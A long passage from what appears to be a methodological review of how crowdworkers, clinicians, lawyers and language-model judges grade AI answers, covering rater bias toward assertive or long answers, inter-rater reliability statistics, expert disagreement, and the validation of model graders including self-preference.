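The authors found the most errors in the authoritative outputs, where the crowdworkers found the fewest. The cautious outputs tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, so they may really have been more accurate. The authors also knew what they were testing, and checked too few outputs to give precise error rates. But these problems are unlikely to explain such a wide gap between the authors and the crowdworkers.

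The crowdworkers had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. But they earned 60 pence a pair and a median of over £13 an hour, so a typical worker must have spent less than three minutes checking two texts for several kinds of error. Graders working that quickly will tend to judge what they can see at a glance.

Separate ratings of overall quality also rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68). This doesn't show that assertiveness caused the higher ratings, since better answers may also sound more assertive. Longer answers also got higher ratings, until they became repetitive.

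Current models make far fewer elementary mistakes than the models in these two studies, but graders' habits have changed less. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators took dense text and many references as signs of quality, even when the references were only doubtfully relevant. They also missed factual errors and contradictions.

Citations can mislead voters in a similar way. In *Search Arena* (2025), people compared answers from models that search the web. Citations that supported a claim made an answer more popular, with a weight of 0.29, but irrelevant citations had almost the same effect, at 0.27. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. Voters on *SciArena*, by contrast, preferred citations that were relevant and correctly attributed. Perhaps people who ask about scientific literature are more used to checking references.

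Experts are also short of time. The median clinician in *MedArena* spent 55 seconds on a pair of answers. Two typical answers there total about 1,300 words, which take roughly five minutes to read. Most clinicians can't have read both answers in full, let alone checked them, unless they read much of the text while it was still appearing on screen. Clinicians explained their choice in about a tenth of votes. A third of the reasons they gave were about depth and detail, and only a fifth were about accuracy.

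However, some of those reasons show that experts can catch errors. One clinician identified the structure in a slide of brain tissue and pointed out that a model had invented a different one. Another noticed a reference that did not seem to exist.

### What doctors and patients notice

Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education*, had doctors and patients grade the same answers. The 263 questions came from a Chinese book for people with inflammatory bowel disease, a long-term illness of the gut. Eight specialists wrote most of the book's answers and 55 other practitioners contributed, so the human baseline was much stronger than a quick forum reply. The researchers entered the questions into GPT-3.5 in September 2023 and clarified a question up to three times if the model misinterpreted a term.

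Three specialists and three patients read both answers to each question without being told the source. They preferred ChatGPT's in 48.4% of the 1,578 comparisons, which is not significantly different from half. Average accuracy scores were almost identical, at 4.12 for ChatGPT and 4.11 for the doctors, but the specialists and the patients disagreed about which answers were more accurate.

| Quality | Higher score from specialists | Higher score from patients |
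|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Doctors (*p* = 0.02) | ChatGPT (*p* < 0.001) |
| Completeness | ChatGPT (*p* < 0.001) | ChatGPT (*p* < 0.001) |
| Overall quality | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Averaging across all six graders hid this disagreement because the differences cancelled out. Both were small, equivalent to standardized mean differences of about 0.20 in favour of the doctors among the specialists and 0.29 in favour of ChatGPT among the patients.

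The specialists' verdict is the less certain of the two. Elsewhere in the paper, Yan and colleagues adjusted for having run many tests and treated a *p*-value of 0.03 as not significant. By the same standard, 0.02 might not be significant either. All three specialists were co-authors, and the paper mentions no rule against their having read the book, as there was for the patients. They may have recognised some of its answers or favoured advice that matched their own practice. With only three people in each group, one unusual grader could also have changed the result.

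The paper's results on empathy are unclear. Yan and colleagues write that ChatGPT did worse and that patients in particular found the doctors more empathetic, but the published averages are 4.06 for ChatGPT and 3.99 for the doctors. Since the specialists saw almost no difference, those averages would mean that the patients favoured ChatGPT.

The spread of the accuracy scores is more informative than the average. ChatGPT received more high scores than the doctors (81.1% against 76.9%), but also more than twice as many low ones (2.4% against 1.1%). It once mistook the names of common medicines for the scientific names of mosquitoes, and did not correct the error when questioned. Such failures matter a great deal to the people who get the wrong advice, but a few of them barely change an average of 1,578 ratings.

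Most patients would notice an answer about mosquitoes, but they are less likely to notice a treatment threshold that is slightly wrong or the omission of a test that a specialist would order. Experts can compare an answer with what they know, including what it should contain. Patients without that knowledge have to judge accuracy from the answer itself, and a thorough answer looks accurate. Scores for completeness and accuracy were strongly correlated in this study, at 0.76 for ChatGPT's answers and 0.79 for the doctors'.

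Longer answers are not the only ones that mislead lay readers. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, used answers from GPT-3 and from doctors on a health website, all averaging between 40 and 47 words. Four physicians had sorted GPT-3's answers by accuracy. In an experiment with 96 members of the public, who did not know the sources, the ratings were:

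| Source | Called valid | Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | Would follow the advice (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| GPT-3, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Doctors | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |

The public rated GPT-3's less accurate answers only slightly lower than its accurate ones, and no lower than the doctors' answers. Shekar and colleagues see this as dangerous, but some of the "low accuracy" answers may have been no worse than the doctors' own. The physicians who sorted the answers by accuracy knew that they came from AI, and when other physicians graded the AI's and the doctors' answers blind, they found no significant difference in accuracy. It is safer to conclude that the public were poor at telling GPT-3's better answers from its worse ones.

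Lay preference is most misleading when an answer's value depends on a fact the reader can't check, such as a dose. It is a better guide to whether an answer is clear, kind or practical, and patients may know more about this than their doctors. Patients had helped write the book's answers to 20 of the questions about bowel disease, mainly on psychological matters, and the book scored significantly higher than ChatGPT for overall quality on those questions.

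### Scoring errors and harm separately

Because a vote doesn't record how bad the losing answer was, researchers also need to record what was wrong in each answer, what was missing and how much harm could follow. In *Using ChatGPT to evaluate cancer myths and misconceptions*, experts judged only accuracy, without knowing the source of each answer. They rated 100% of the American National Cancer Institute's answers and 96.9% of ChatGPT's as accurate. The two sets differed little in length. But there were only 13 questions, all about well-known myths, and a yes-or-no score doesn't show how serious an error is.

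Asking the same graders for a separate accuracy score doesn't fully isolate accuracy from preference. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues showed crowdworkers some answers that belonged to a different question. The crowdworkers rightly marked these as irrelevant, but they also rated them as less factual and more self-contradictory, although neither fault depends on the question. They apparently judged the answers bad overall and then marked them down on other qualities too.

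Crowdworkers who checked an output for errors before rating it gave overall ratings that reflected the errors more closely than the ratings of people who only rated it. Researchers who want to know what users like should therefore ask one group for preferences and another for errors, but those who want a careful verdict from experts may do better to have them check for errors first.

Omissions need particular attention because a grader has to notice something that isn't there. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, makes this point about doctors who check drafts. Graders could instead check each answer against a list of what a good answer must contain, written before anyone reads the answers.

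*IatroBench* (2026) shows why omissions need their own score. It rates models' medical answers separately for harm from what they include and harm from what they leave out. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 averaged 0.09 for included content and 1.13 for omissions, and all six models scored above zero for harmful omissions. A test that counted only false statements would have made GPT-5.2 look almost harmless. But the grader was a version of Claude Opus, and Opus also had the lowest omission score, so human experts need to confirm the models' ranking.

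Human answers need the same scrutiny as AI answers. *First, do NOHARM* compares AI systems with non-specialist physicians and estimates the harm of doing nothing, so readers can judge whether imperfect advice is better than none. Scoring answers for harm can also favour the AI, as it did with ChatGPT on the German patient website.

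## Disagreement among experts and the uncertainty it leaves

The three graders in the Hannover drug study almost always preferred the physicians' answers, but they often disagreed about which answers contained errors. A panel's average score does not show such disagreements, which affect how far readers can trust the score of any one answer and how likely a different panel is to reach the same verdict.

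### Krippendorff's alpha

Because graders sometimes agree by luck, researchers use measures of inter-rater reliability, which show how far graders agree beyond what chance would produce. Krichevsky and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha:

*α* = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the observed disagreement, or how often two graders gave different verdicts on the same item. *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance, or how often two verdicts drawn at random from the whole study would differ. The coefficient is 1 when graders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. On rating scales, a bigger gap between two scores counts as more disagreement.

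| What the graders judged | *α* | 95% interval | Conventional label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which answer was better | 0.943 | 0.910 to 0.972 | Reliable |
| Quality of information | 0.789 | 0.759 to 0.817 | Moderate |
| Whether an answer contained an error | 0.486 | 0.391 to 0.582 | Insufficient |
| Quality of language | −0.160 | −0.268 to −0.052 | Insufficient |

The labels change at 0.800 and 0.667. Because the values vary so much, Krichevsky and colleagues advise drawing only tentative conclusions from the study. But the two low values have different causes, and neither casts much doubt on the main result.

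#### One set of votes, two values of alpha

The published votes allow a reconstruction of the figure for preference. There were 70 queries and three graders, so 210 votes, of which only three went to ChatGPT. Suppose those three fell on different queries. Each of these queries has three pairs of graders, and two of the pairs disagree, so:

*D*ₒ = (3 × 2/3) / 70 = 0.0286

The expected disagreement depends on how the researchers coded the votes. The graders saw "response A" and "response B" in random order. If the votes divided evenly between the two letters, 105 to 105, then:

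*D*ₑ = (2 × 105 × 105) / (210 × 209) = 0.502

That gives an alpha of 0.943, which matches the published value. If the researchers had instead coded each vote as "physician" or "ChatGPT", the split would have been 207 to 3:

*D*ₑ = (2 × 207 × 3) / (210 × 209) = 0.0283

Alpha would then have been about −0.01, from exactly the same votes.

Both values are correct, but they use different baselines for chance agreement. Graders who couldn't tell the answers apart would pick A or B at random, so matching on the letter 97% of the time is far above chance. When the votes are coded by source, almost every vote is "physician", so two votes drawn at random nearly always match. Alpha then depends on whether the graders agreed about which few queries ChatGPT won, and in this reconstruction they never did. The count of 207 votes to 3 shows how strongly the panel preferred the physicians, which neither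 value measures.

Other studies have the same problem when nearly all ratings are alike. *Quality Assessment of Physician Discharge Summaries* reports an alpha of only 0.02 for language and clarity, but a Gwet's AC2 of 0.88, a coefficient that is less distorted by lopsided ratings. The low alpha may still reflect a real weakness in the scale, because if almost every summary gets the same score, the scores can't separate good summaries from mediocre ones. Researchers should therefore publish the plain percentage of agreement next to any coefficient.

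#### Errors and language

The graders' disagreement about errors was more serious. Three graders judged each of the 140 answers, and 115 of their 420 verdicts reported an error, which makes the disagreement expected by chance 0.399. If the published alpha of 0.486 covers both sets of answers, the graders must have split on 43 answers, and all three can have reported an error in at most 24. In that case, for most of the answers that anyone marked as wrong, at least one other grader saw no error.

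The graders' comments show that they sometimes counted an omission as an error. They may therefore have disagreed partly because they had different ideas of what an error is, and partly because they overlooked some errors.

The negative alpha for language exaggerates the graders' disagreement. The graders with one, four and 23 years of experience gave the physicians' language median scores of 5, 5 and 4, and ChatGPT's 4, 5 and 3. If every score had equalled its grader's median, alpha would have been about −0.20, with squared differences as the measure of disagreement. Yet two graders would always have preferred the physicians' language, and the one with four years of experience would have rated every pair equal. The most experienced grader was stricter than the others, and as *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* points out, alpha does not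 distinguish a consistent difference like this from random error.

### Why 585 ratings are not 585 observations

ChatGPT's 78.6% win rate in the Reddit study by Ayers and colleagues comes from 585 votes. If all of them were independent, the 95% margin of error would be:

1.96 × √(0.786 × 0.214 / 585) = 3.3 percentage points

But there were only 195 questions, with three votes on each. When each question gets *m* votes and any two votes on the same question have a correlation of *ρ*, the variance grows by a factor of:

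1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

With three votes and an assumed correlation of 0.5, the variance doubles and the margin of error becomes 4.7 points. The 585 votes then carry about as much information as 293 independent ones.

Both margins describe how the results might vary if the same graders judged a different sample of questions, not if different experts did the grading. Five people cast all the votes, an average of 117 each, so one grader's preference for long answers could have affected about a fifth of the data. Adding thousands of questions would make the estimate of these five people's preferences more precise, but it wouldn't show whether other doctors share them.

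### Allowing for other graders

Statisticians deal with this by adding random effects to a model of the ratings. They treat the questions and the graders as samples from larger groups, estimate how much each group varies, and widen the margin of error to match. A model for comparing ratings of two sources could be:

*Y* = *μ* + *q* + *g* + *s*(*β* + *h*) + *ε*

Here *Y* is one rating and *μ* is the average rating of the human answers. The random effect *q* is how highly answers to this question tend to score, and the random effect *g* is how lenient this grader is. The variable *s* is 1 for a language model's answer and 0 for a person's, so *β* is the language model's average lead. The random effect *h* is how far the lead this grader gives differs from that average, and *ε* is everything else.

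A grader who especially likes machine prose changes the gap between the two sources' scores. This kind of preference matters more for a comparison than overall strictness, which lowers both scores by the same amount.

In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses*, Guo, Lai and colleagues (2026) used random effects in a study of advice to people with diabetes. Six senior British clinicians and a system built on GPT-5.1 answered questions about 12 invented patients with real glucose readings. Each answer received blind ratings from three of the clinicians, none of whom had written it. The system averaged 4.37 out of 5 and the clinicians 3.58. The estimated difference was 0.78, with a 95% interval of 0.69 to 0.87.

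The raters agreed surprisingly little, given how clear the result was. The intraclass correlation, which estimates the share of the variation in single ratings that comes from real differences between answers, was 0.27 for overall quality and 0.09 for accuracy. A single rating of accuracy was therefore mostly noise. But random noise largely cancels out when 432 ratings of each source are averaged, so a panel can establish an average difference even when its ratings of individual answers are unreliable.

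The interval is probably too narrow for a claim about clinicians in general. The statistical model allowed for differences between patient cases (roughly *q*) and in how strict the clinicians were (roughly *g*), but it had no *h*, so it held the system's lead constant across raters. The same six clinicians also wrote all the human answers. Six others might have written better answers or liked the system's answers less.

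*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) uses simulations to show how much it can matter who gave which rating. The researchers resampled the ratings of 123 people who had all judged the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. In one comparison of two simulated models with 5,000 ratings, the *p*-value was 0.019 when the analysis ignored the raters' identities and 0.045 when it tracked them. Ratings by the same expert are dependent in the same way when that expert grades many answers, although the study did not involve expert comparisons with a human baseline.

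A simpler method is to treat each grader as one data point. In Hannover, the three graders preferred the physicians' answers in 98.6%, 97.1% and 100% of cases. With only three data points, the multiplier for a 95% margin of error is 4.3 instead of 1.96, but the margin is still only about 3.5 percentage points because the three results are so close. That margin would apply to other pharmacology experts if the graders were a random sample of them. But the graders were co-authors of the paper, and no formula can correct for how they were chosen.

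### Mistakes and differences of opinion

Adding graders helps if disagreement comes from mistakes, because a second physician may catch a dangerous dose that the first missed. But if the two physicians prefer different answers, the answer with the highest average score may be one that neither would choose.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzes disagreement in 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians. Each judgment was a yes or no on whether an AI answer met a particular criterion, such as seeking missing context. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Differences in strictness between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in judgments, while differences between criteria explained 15.8%.

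Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the remaining 81.8% of the variation to physicians' reactions to particular cases and to chance. That overstates the disagreement, because the remainder also includes real differences in the answers, which the physicians agreed on. Calculated from the published disagreement rate, disagreement accounts for roughly 60% of the total variation.

Their most useful finding concerns missing information:

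| Type of question | Cases on which physicians split |
|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 13.2% |
| Medicine itself has no clear answer | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

Physicians didn't disagree more when the medical evidence was unclear, perhaps because they could agree that a good answer should admit the uncertainty. When the question left out something important, each physician may have filled the gap differently. Giving graders more background could therefore reduce some disagreement, though these two kinds of uncertainty explained only about 3% of it.

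#### Three psychiatrists with different standards

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) offers better evidence of disagreement about values. Three psychiatrists rated 360 answers from four language models to invented messages about mental health. They used a rubric that described in detail what each score meant, and first spent 90 minutes discussing it and practising together. The intraclass correlations for the eight qualities they scored were still only 0.09 to 0.30.

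The psychiatrists agreed least about whether the answers were clear enough about the limits of AI, where alpha was −0.203. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the answers a 2 out of 5, including in 163 of the 170 cases where another gave the same answer a 4.

Interviews with the psychiatrists showed why their scores differed. The stricter one gave high scores only if the answer explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Both had read the answers correctly, so a closer reading would not have resolved the disagreement.

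A steady difference in strictness between raters is enough to produce a negative alpha, as with the language scores in Hannover. The negative alpha that Jafari and colleagues report therefore doesn't support their conclusion that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others systematically scored low. Their broader claim that each psychiatrist followed a coherent philosophy is also less certain, because it depends on one interview with each of three people and partly on scores for potential harm, and the paper contradicts itself on whether a high harm score is good or bad.

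The psychiatrists disagreed more about answers involving suicide than about those involving attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Scores differed from the panel's mean by an average of 0.60 points for suicide and 0.46 for ADHD. Average scores may therefore be least reliable on questions where a bad answer could do the most harm.

#### Legal answers

Lawyers' agreement varies with the task. In *LEXam* (2025), three legal experts blindly scored 50 answers to law exam questions from 0 to 10. Their scores had an average correlation of 0.70, so they ranked the answers fairly similarly, but the scores differed by 1.95 points on average. In *AIReg-Bench* (2025), legal experts judged whether technical documents complied with the European Union's AI Act. Their alpha was 0.651, just below the usual minimum, even though they had attended a training session.

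Experts seem to find it harder to agree on persuasiveness. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), two law graduates chose which of two AI-written arguments was more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on 100 of 180 pairs, or 56%, barely more than chance. Two experts who graded the same office work in *GDPval* agreed about 71% of the time. Some of the law graduates' disagreement could come from pairs of similarly strong arguments rather than from different ideas of good advocacy.

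### What rubrics and discussion can do

A rubric helps most when graders are looking for facts. In *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025), lawyers first scored answers as a whole on a five-point scale, then judged them again after a system had split each one into separate points. Agreement about correctness rose by 11%, but agreement about relevance stayed low. Splitting an answer makes a false statement harder to overlook, but lawyers still have to decide which true statements are relevant.

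Researchers can force agreement on almost anything with a strict enough rule. If the psychiatrists' rubric had capped the score of any answer that didn't identify itself as AI, their scores would have been much closer. But the researchers would then have settled the question of values themselves, and the higher alpha would have shown only that the psychiatrists could follow the rule.

The psychiatrists' scores still differed greatly after their training session, and because the study had no untrained comparison group, it can't show how much the training helped. Discussion after grading can reveal that someone missed an error, but graders may also just defer to a senior colleague. Graders should therefore record their scores independently first, and researchers should keep these scores alongside any revised ones.

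Where experts legitimately disagree, graders can give an answer credit for explaining the disagreement. *Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models* (Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues, 2025) evaluated AI systems on high-temperature superconductivity, a field of physics with several competing theories. Its rubric rewarded systems for presenting different viewpoints where physicists disagree, so graders who favored opposing theories could give the same answer a high score.

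### How many questions and graders

The right numbers depend on what the study is for. To score individual answers reliably, researchers need many graders for each answer. The usual formula for the reliability of an average over *k* graders is:

*R* = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Here *r* is the reliability of a single grader. In the diabetes study, *r* was 0.27 for overall quality, and averaging three raters increased it to 0.53. Reaching 0.80 would take about 11 raters per answer for overall quality and about 42 for accuracy, where *r* was 0.09. Writing clearer criteria would cost less than hiring 42 diabetes specialists. Averaging only makes the panel's mean more stable, so if graders hold different standards, as the three psychiatrists did, it would produce a precise compromise between those standards.

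Researchers can estimate how two sources compare on average more precisely by adding questions and graders than by collecting repeated votes on the same question. The next table shows approximate 95% margins of error for 585 votes with a win rate of 78.6%. The margins are based on an assumed correlation of 0.5 between votes on the same question and an assumed standard deviation of 10 percentage points in the win rate from one grader to another.

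| | 5 graders | 39 graders |
|---|---|---|
| 195 questions, three votes each | 9.9 points | 5.6 points |
| 585 questions, one vote each | 9.3 points | 4.5 points |

With a panel of five graders, tripling the number of questions barely reduces the uncertainty, because most of it comes from the choice of graders. Spreading the same number of votes over 39 graders reduces it much more, and each would judge only 15 pairs. The real advantage is even larger, because researchers with five graders must also estimate from those five how much graders differ.

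If only one expert judges each question, researchers can't measure how often experts agree. A reasonable compromise is to have several experts judge a random subset, perhaps 50 questions, and one expert judge each of the rest. The experts should come from different institutions, and ideally none should be an author of the study.

Researchers should also publish every vote with an anonymous code for the grader. Readers could then see whether a win rate of 60% came from ten graders who each chose the model's answer slightly more often than the person's, or from six who always chose it and four who never did.

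## Model graders compared with expert graders

Expert grading is slow, and some experts are expensive. Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) point out in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* that many American tax lawyers charge over $1,000 an hour. At that rate, few research teams can pay several of them to grade hundreds of answers. A language model can grade thousands in an afternoon for a small fraction of the price.

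Model graders also give fairly repeatable scores, whereas a tired expert may mark the same answer differently on another day. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three models grade 15 exam answers three times each. Agreement between a model's own runs, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.998 for Claude 4.6 Opus, 0.945 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.877 for GPT-5.4 Pro. Two of the three models changed some of their scores between runs, even though the team had chosen the setting that makes output as predictable as possible.

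A repeatable grader can make the same mistake every time, so researchers still have to check it against experts.

### How to validate a model grader

The usual test of a model grader starts with pairs of answers that experts have already judged, ideally with several experts per pair. The model gets the same questions, answers and instructions, with the answers unlabelled and in random order. Researchers then calculate how often the model agrees with an expert and how often two experts agree with each other. If two experts agree only 65% of the time, 65% agreement between the model and an expert is about as good as anyone could expect. The automated grader for *GDPval* agreed with experts about 5 percentage points less often than experts agreed with each other.

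When one verdict is far more common than the other, much of a model grader's agreement with another grader can be due to chance, as with human graders. Two language models that screened research papers for *Whose Safety?* (2026) agreed 85% of the time on whether a paper passed the initial screen, but the published figures imply that they would have agreed about 72% of the time by chance.

How well a model appears to agree with experts also depends on whether researchers compare it with one expert or with an average. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-4o's ratings of replies to pupils' maths mistakes with those of experienced tutors. People wrote some of the replies and GPT-4o wrote the others, and the tutors did not know how each was produced. Eight tutors took part, and six of them rated each reply.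 The average of six tutors' ratings of overall quality had a reliability of 0.81 for one set of replies and 0.77 for the other. The formula for averaging graders gives a reliability of only about 0.42 and 0.36 for a single tutor. A model's ratings will usually correlate better with the average than with one tutor's noisier ratings. Comparing the model's correlation with the average to the correlation between two individual tutors would therefore overstate how well the model does relative to a tutor.

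### Physicians and models grade the same clinical answers

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), one of the largest tests of this kind, compared answers from three general-purpose models with answers from OpenEvidence, an AI tool for doctors. The study included no human-written answers, so it is about the graders and doesn't show how AI compares with physicians.

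The team used 620 questions that American physicians had typed into OpenEvidence during one week in June 2026, lightly reworded to protect privacy. OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians, and 149 completed the survey. Each saw questions from their own specialty, with two unlabelled answers in random order and identical formatting. They chose the better answer on five qualities, or called a tie, and took a median of about two minutes. The main analysis covers physicians who saw the answers without citations.

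The table shows each system's win difference, which is the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost.

| Quality | OpenEvidence | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +24.7 | −2.1 | −1.5 | −21.1 |
| Clinical utility | +29.6 | +3.5 | −13.7 | −19.4 |
| Source quality | +38.8 | −2.7 | −14.1 | −22.1 |
| Verifiability | +26.2 | +0.5 | −8.6 | −18.0 |
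| Completeness | +30.9 | +3.1 | −3.8 | −30.2 |

OpenEvidence came first on every quality and GPT-5.5 came last. Length may explain part of GPT-5.5's result, because its answer was shorter in 83.4% of its comparisons. When its answer was longer, its win difference for accuracy was +2.1, which is not significantly different from zero.

OpenEvidence had a stake in the result. It supplied the questions, ran the survey and paid the physicians. However, none of the authors work for it, and the statistician analysed the data without knowing which system was which. Physicians with an OpenEvidence account favoured it more for accuracy (+33.8) than those without one (+22.6). Its lead was also smaller, at +14.1, on questions from HealthBench, an independent set of medical test questions. Feng and colleagues also cite a study from the same month in which general-purpose models beat specialised tools.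 That study used 12 graders from one institution and questions from an institution's ChatGPT system.

#### The models' rankings

Feng and colleagues then gave the same pairs to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, again unlabelled and in random order. They prompted each model to judge as an expert American physician, using the same five qualities and scale.

The team compared the resulting rankings with the physicians' using Kendall's tau:

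*τ* = (*S* − *R*) / (*S* + *R*)

*S* is the number of pairs of systems that appear in the same order in both rankings, and *R* is the number that appear in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1 and reversed rankings score −1. Four systems make six pairs, so the five qualities give 30 pairs. The last column follows from the published averages if no systems tied.

| Grader | Average tau with physicians | Pairs in the same order |
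|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 | 22 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.267 | 19 of 30 |
| All three models combined | −0.067 | 14 of 30 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.200 | 12 of 30 |

The models generally agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was best, but ranked the other systems differently. GPT-5.5's average tau was negative, so it can't have put OpenEvidence first on all five qualities. If it had, at least three of the six pairs of systems would have matched the physicians' order each time, and the average could not have been below zero.

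For comparison, the paper reports that two physicians who judged the same pair agreed 74% to 77% of the time, counting answers within one step of each other on a five-point scale as agreement. By that definition, two people choosing at random would agree 52% of the time. The physicians' rate is also hard to compare with tau, because it measures agreement on single verdicts rather than whole rankings.

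The separate results for physicians with and without an OpenEvidence account are a better basis for comparison. The two groups' rankings put 25 of the 30 pairs in the same order, which gives an average tau of 0.67. The comparison is rough because these results include physicians who saw citations. Still, the two groups agreed with each other better than any of the models agreed with the full panel, even though each group was smaller than the panel and its ranking therefore less certain.

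Tau is a coarse measure with only four systems, because reversing one pair lowers the tau for a quality by 0.33. The physicians rated Claude and Gemini almost equal for accuracy, so a model that reversed them made only a small error. But near-ties alone can't explain GPT-5.5's result, because it ordered more than half the pairs differently from the physicians.

#### Self-preference

Feng and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 rated its own answers especially highly for accuracy and clinical utility, although no label identified them. It may have recognised its own style, or it may both write short answers and rate short answers highly. The study can't separate these explanations, but either would distort a ranking that includes GPT-5.5.

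A model grader that rates its own answers highly may not be biased, because the answers may be good. Researchers therefore need to compare its ratings with experts' ratings of the same answers. In this study, the physicians put GPT-5.5 last on all five qualities, so it probably didn't rate its own answers highly because they were good.

#### More extreme verdicts

The models' win differences were generally larger than the physicians', which Feng and colleagues call overconfidence. The prompt may have contributed by telling the models to declare a tie only when they could not tell the answers apart.

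Combining many people's votes also makes a panel look more moderate. Suppose 60% of physicians always prefer thorough answers and 40% always prefer brief ones. A thorough system would have a win difference of +20 with that panel, but +100 with a single model grader that shared the majority's taste. The model grader would pick the same winner as the panel but exaggerate how many physicians prefer it.

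### Models as candidates and graders in a Thai bar exam

Akarajaradwong and colleagues tested models as both exam takers and graders. Three examiners trained by the Thai Bar Council wrote three essay questions on partnership and company law, with reference answers, before anyone sat the exam, so no model could have seen the questions in its training text.

The 50 participants were eight models and 42 people, who were law students and practitioners. The people had three hours and wrote by hand. The researchers copied the models' answers into the same kind of booklet, and the examiners did not know that any models were taking part.

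The models averaged 13.1 points out of 30 and the people 12.0, a small difference given how widely scores varied in both groups. Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro each scored 20, one point below the highest-scoring person. The usual pass mark is 15 points, and 15 of the 42 people reached it. The paper reports that two models passed, but its table of scores shows a third, GPT-5.4 Pro, with 16.

#### One missing citation

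In the second part of the study, all three examiners and 26 models graded the same 15 answers, five to each question. The models got the same question, official grading rules and reference answer as the examiners. Three of the models went through the repeat runs and other extra checks.

Alpha was 0.36 among the examiners (95% interval −0.09 to 0.71) and 0.77 among those three models (0.54 to 0.91). The intervals are wide because there were only 15 answers.

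Nearly all of the difference came from one question. Three candidates reached the right conclusion without citing Section 1023/1, a rule that protects people who deal with a company in good faith. The grading rules allow 0 or 1 point for a correct conclusion with unusable reasoning and 7 or 8 for one with good reasoning. They don't cover answers that reach the correct conclusion but lack the decisive citation.

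| Answer without the citation | Strict examiner | Other two examiners | Claude, Gemini and GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 7 and 8 | 5.5, 6 and 5.5 |
| Second | 1 | 7 and 7 | 7, 5.5 and 7 |
| Third | 2 | 6 and 6.5 | 5.5, 6 and 5.5 |

On the other two questions, alpha was 0.75 for both the examiners and the models, so the models were not more consistent in general. Their overall alpha was higher because none of the three models took the strict view.

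Of the 26 models, 22 gave these three answers an average of at least 5 points. GPT-5.4 Nano came closest to the strict examiner, giving two of the answers 1 and 0.5, but it gave the other 5.5. Akarajaradwong and colleagues conclude that models reproduce the majority's reading of the rules and miss the minority's. The data fit that conclusion, but they cover only three answers and one strict examiner, so we can't tell whether half of all Thai examiners would grade this way or hardly any.

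The examiners' disagreement was useful because it exposed a gap in the rules that could lower a candidate's score by six or seven points. A panel of the three models would not have revealed this gap.

#### What agreement hides

The three models would have passed the usual validation test, although none of them ever gave the strict score. Their scores had an average correlation of about 0.63 with an examiner's (calculated from the published figures), compared with 0.60 between two examiners.

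Part of the models' agreement came from the grading rules and reference answer they were all given. Without the grading rules, alpha among the three models fell from 0.77 to 0.57, and without the reference answer it fell to 0.47. A team without a reference answer should therefore not expect an alpha of 0.77.

Some graders also had faults that are easier to see in the raw scores. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave each of the 15 answers either 3.5 or 7.5. GPT-5.4 Mini gave high marks for a correct conclusion even when its comments described the reasoning as wrong or incomplete.

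A model's own exam score poorly predicted how it would grade. Claude 4.6 Opus scored 20 on the exam and Grok 4.1 Fast scored 8, but they gave the three disputed answers similar average marks, 6.0 and 6.5 respectively.

### Research reports, tax strategies and safety proposals

GPT-5.5 was a much better grader of research reports than of clinical answers. In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) compared AI-generated research ideas by having an automated system carry them out and write up the results. They needed thousands of judgements, so they used GPT-5.5 as the grader and checked it on ten pairs of reports. Fifty people with graduate degrees and a background in computer science or AI each judged one pair, with five people per pair.

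GPT-5.5 agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. It matched the expert majority on eight of the ten pairs. But the 95% interval for its agreement with individual experts is 54% to 80%, which includes the experts' 58%. Ten pairs are enough to show that GPT-5.5 is not a very poor grader, but not that it agrees with experts more often than they agree with each other. None of the competing ideas came from GPT-5.5, so it had less opportunity to favour its own work.

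#### Tax strategies

Models did worse when they had to decide whether a legal plan would work. Blair-Stanek and colleagues asked two models to invent strategies for reducing American taxes, using real legal texts. A tax expert graded the strategies from 0 (could not work even with major changes) to 3 (works), and other models then graded a subset with the same written criteria.

The correlation with the expert's grades was 0.48 for both OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5, and 0.30 for Claude 4. Claude never gave a 0, which is a clear fault, and it graded half the strategies higher than the expert did. A correlation of 0.48 may be better than it looks, because the paper acknowledges that some of the grading involved debatable legal judgements, and with only one expert there was no way to measure how closely two tax lawyers would have agreed.

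All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.
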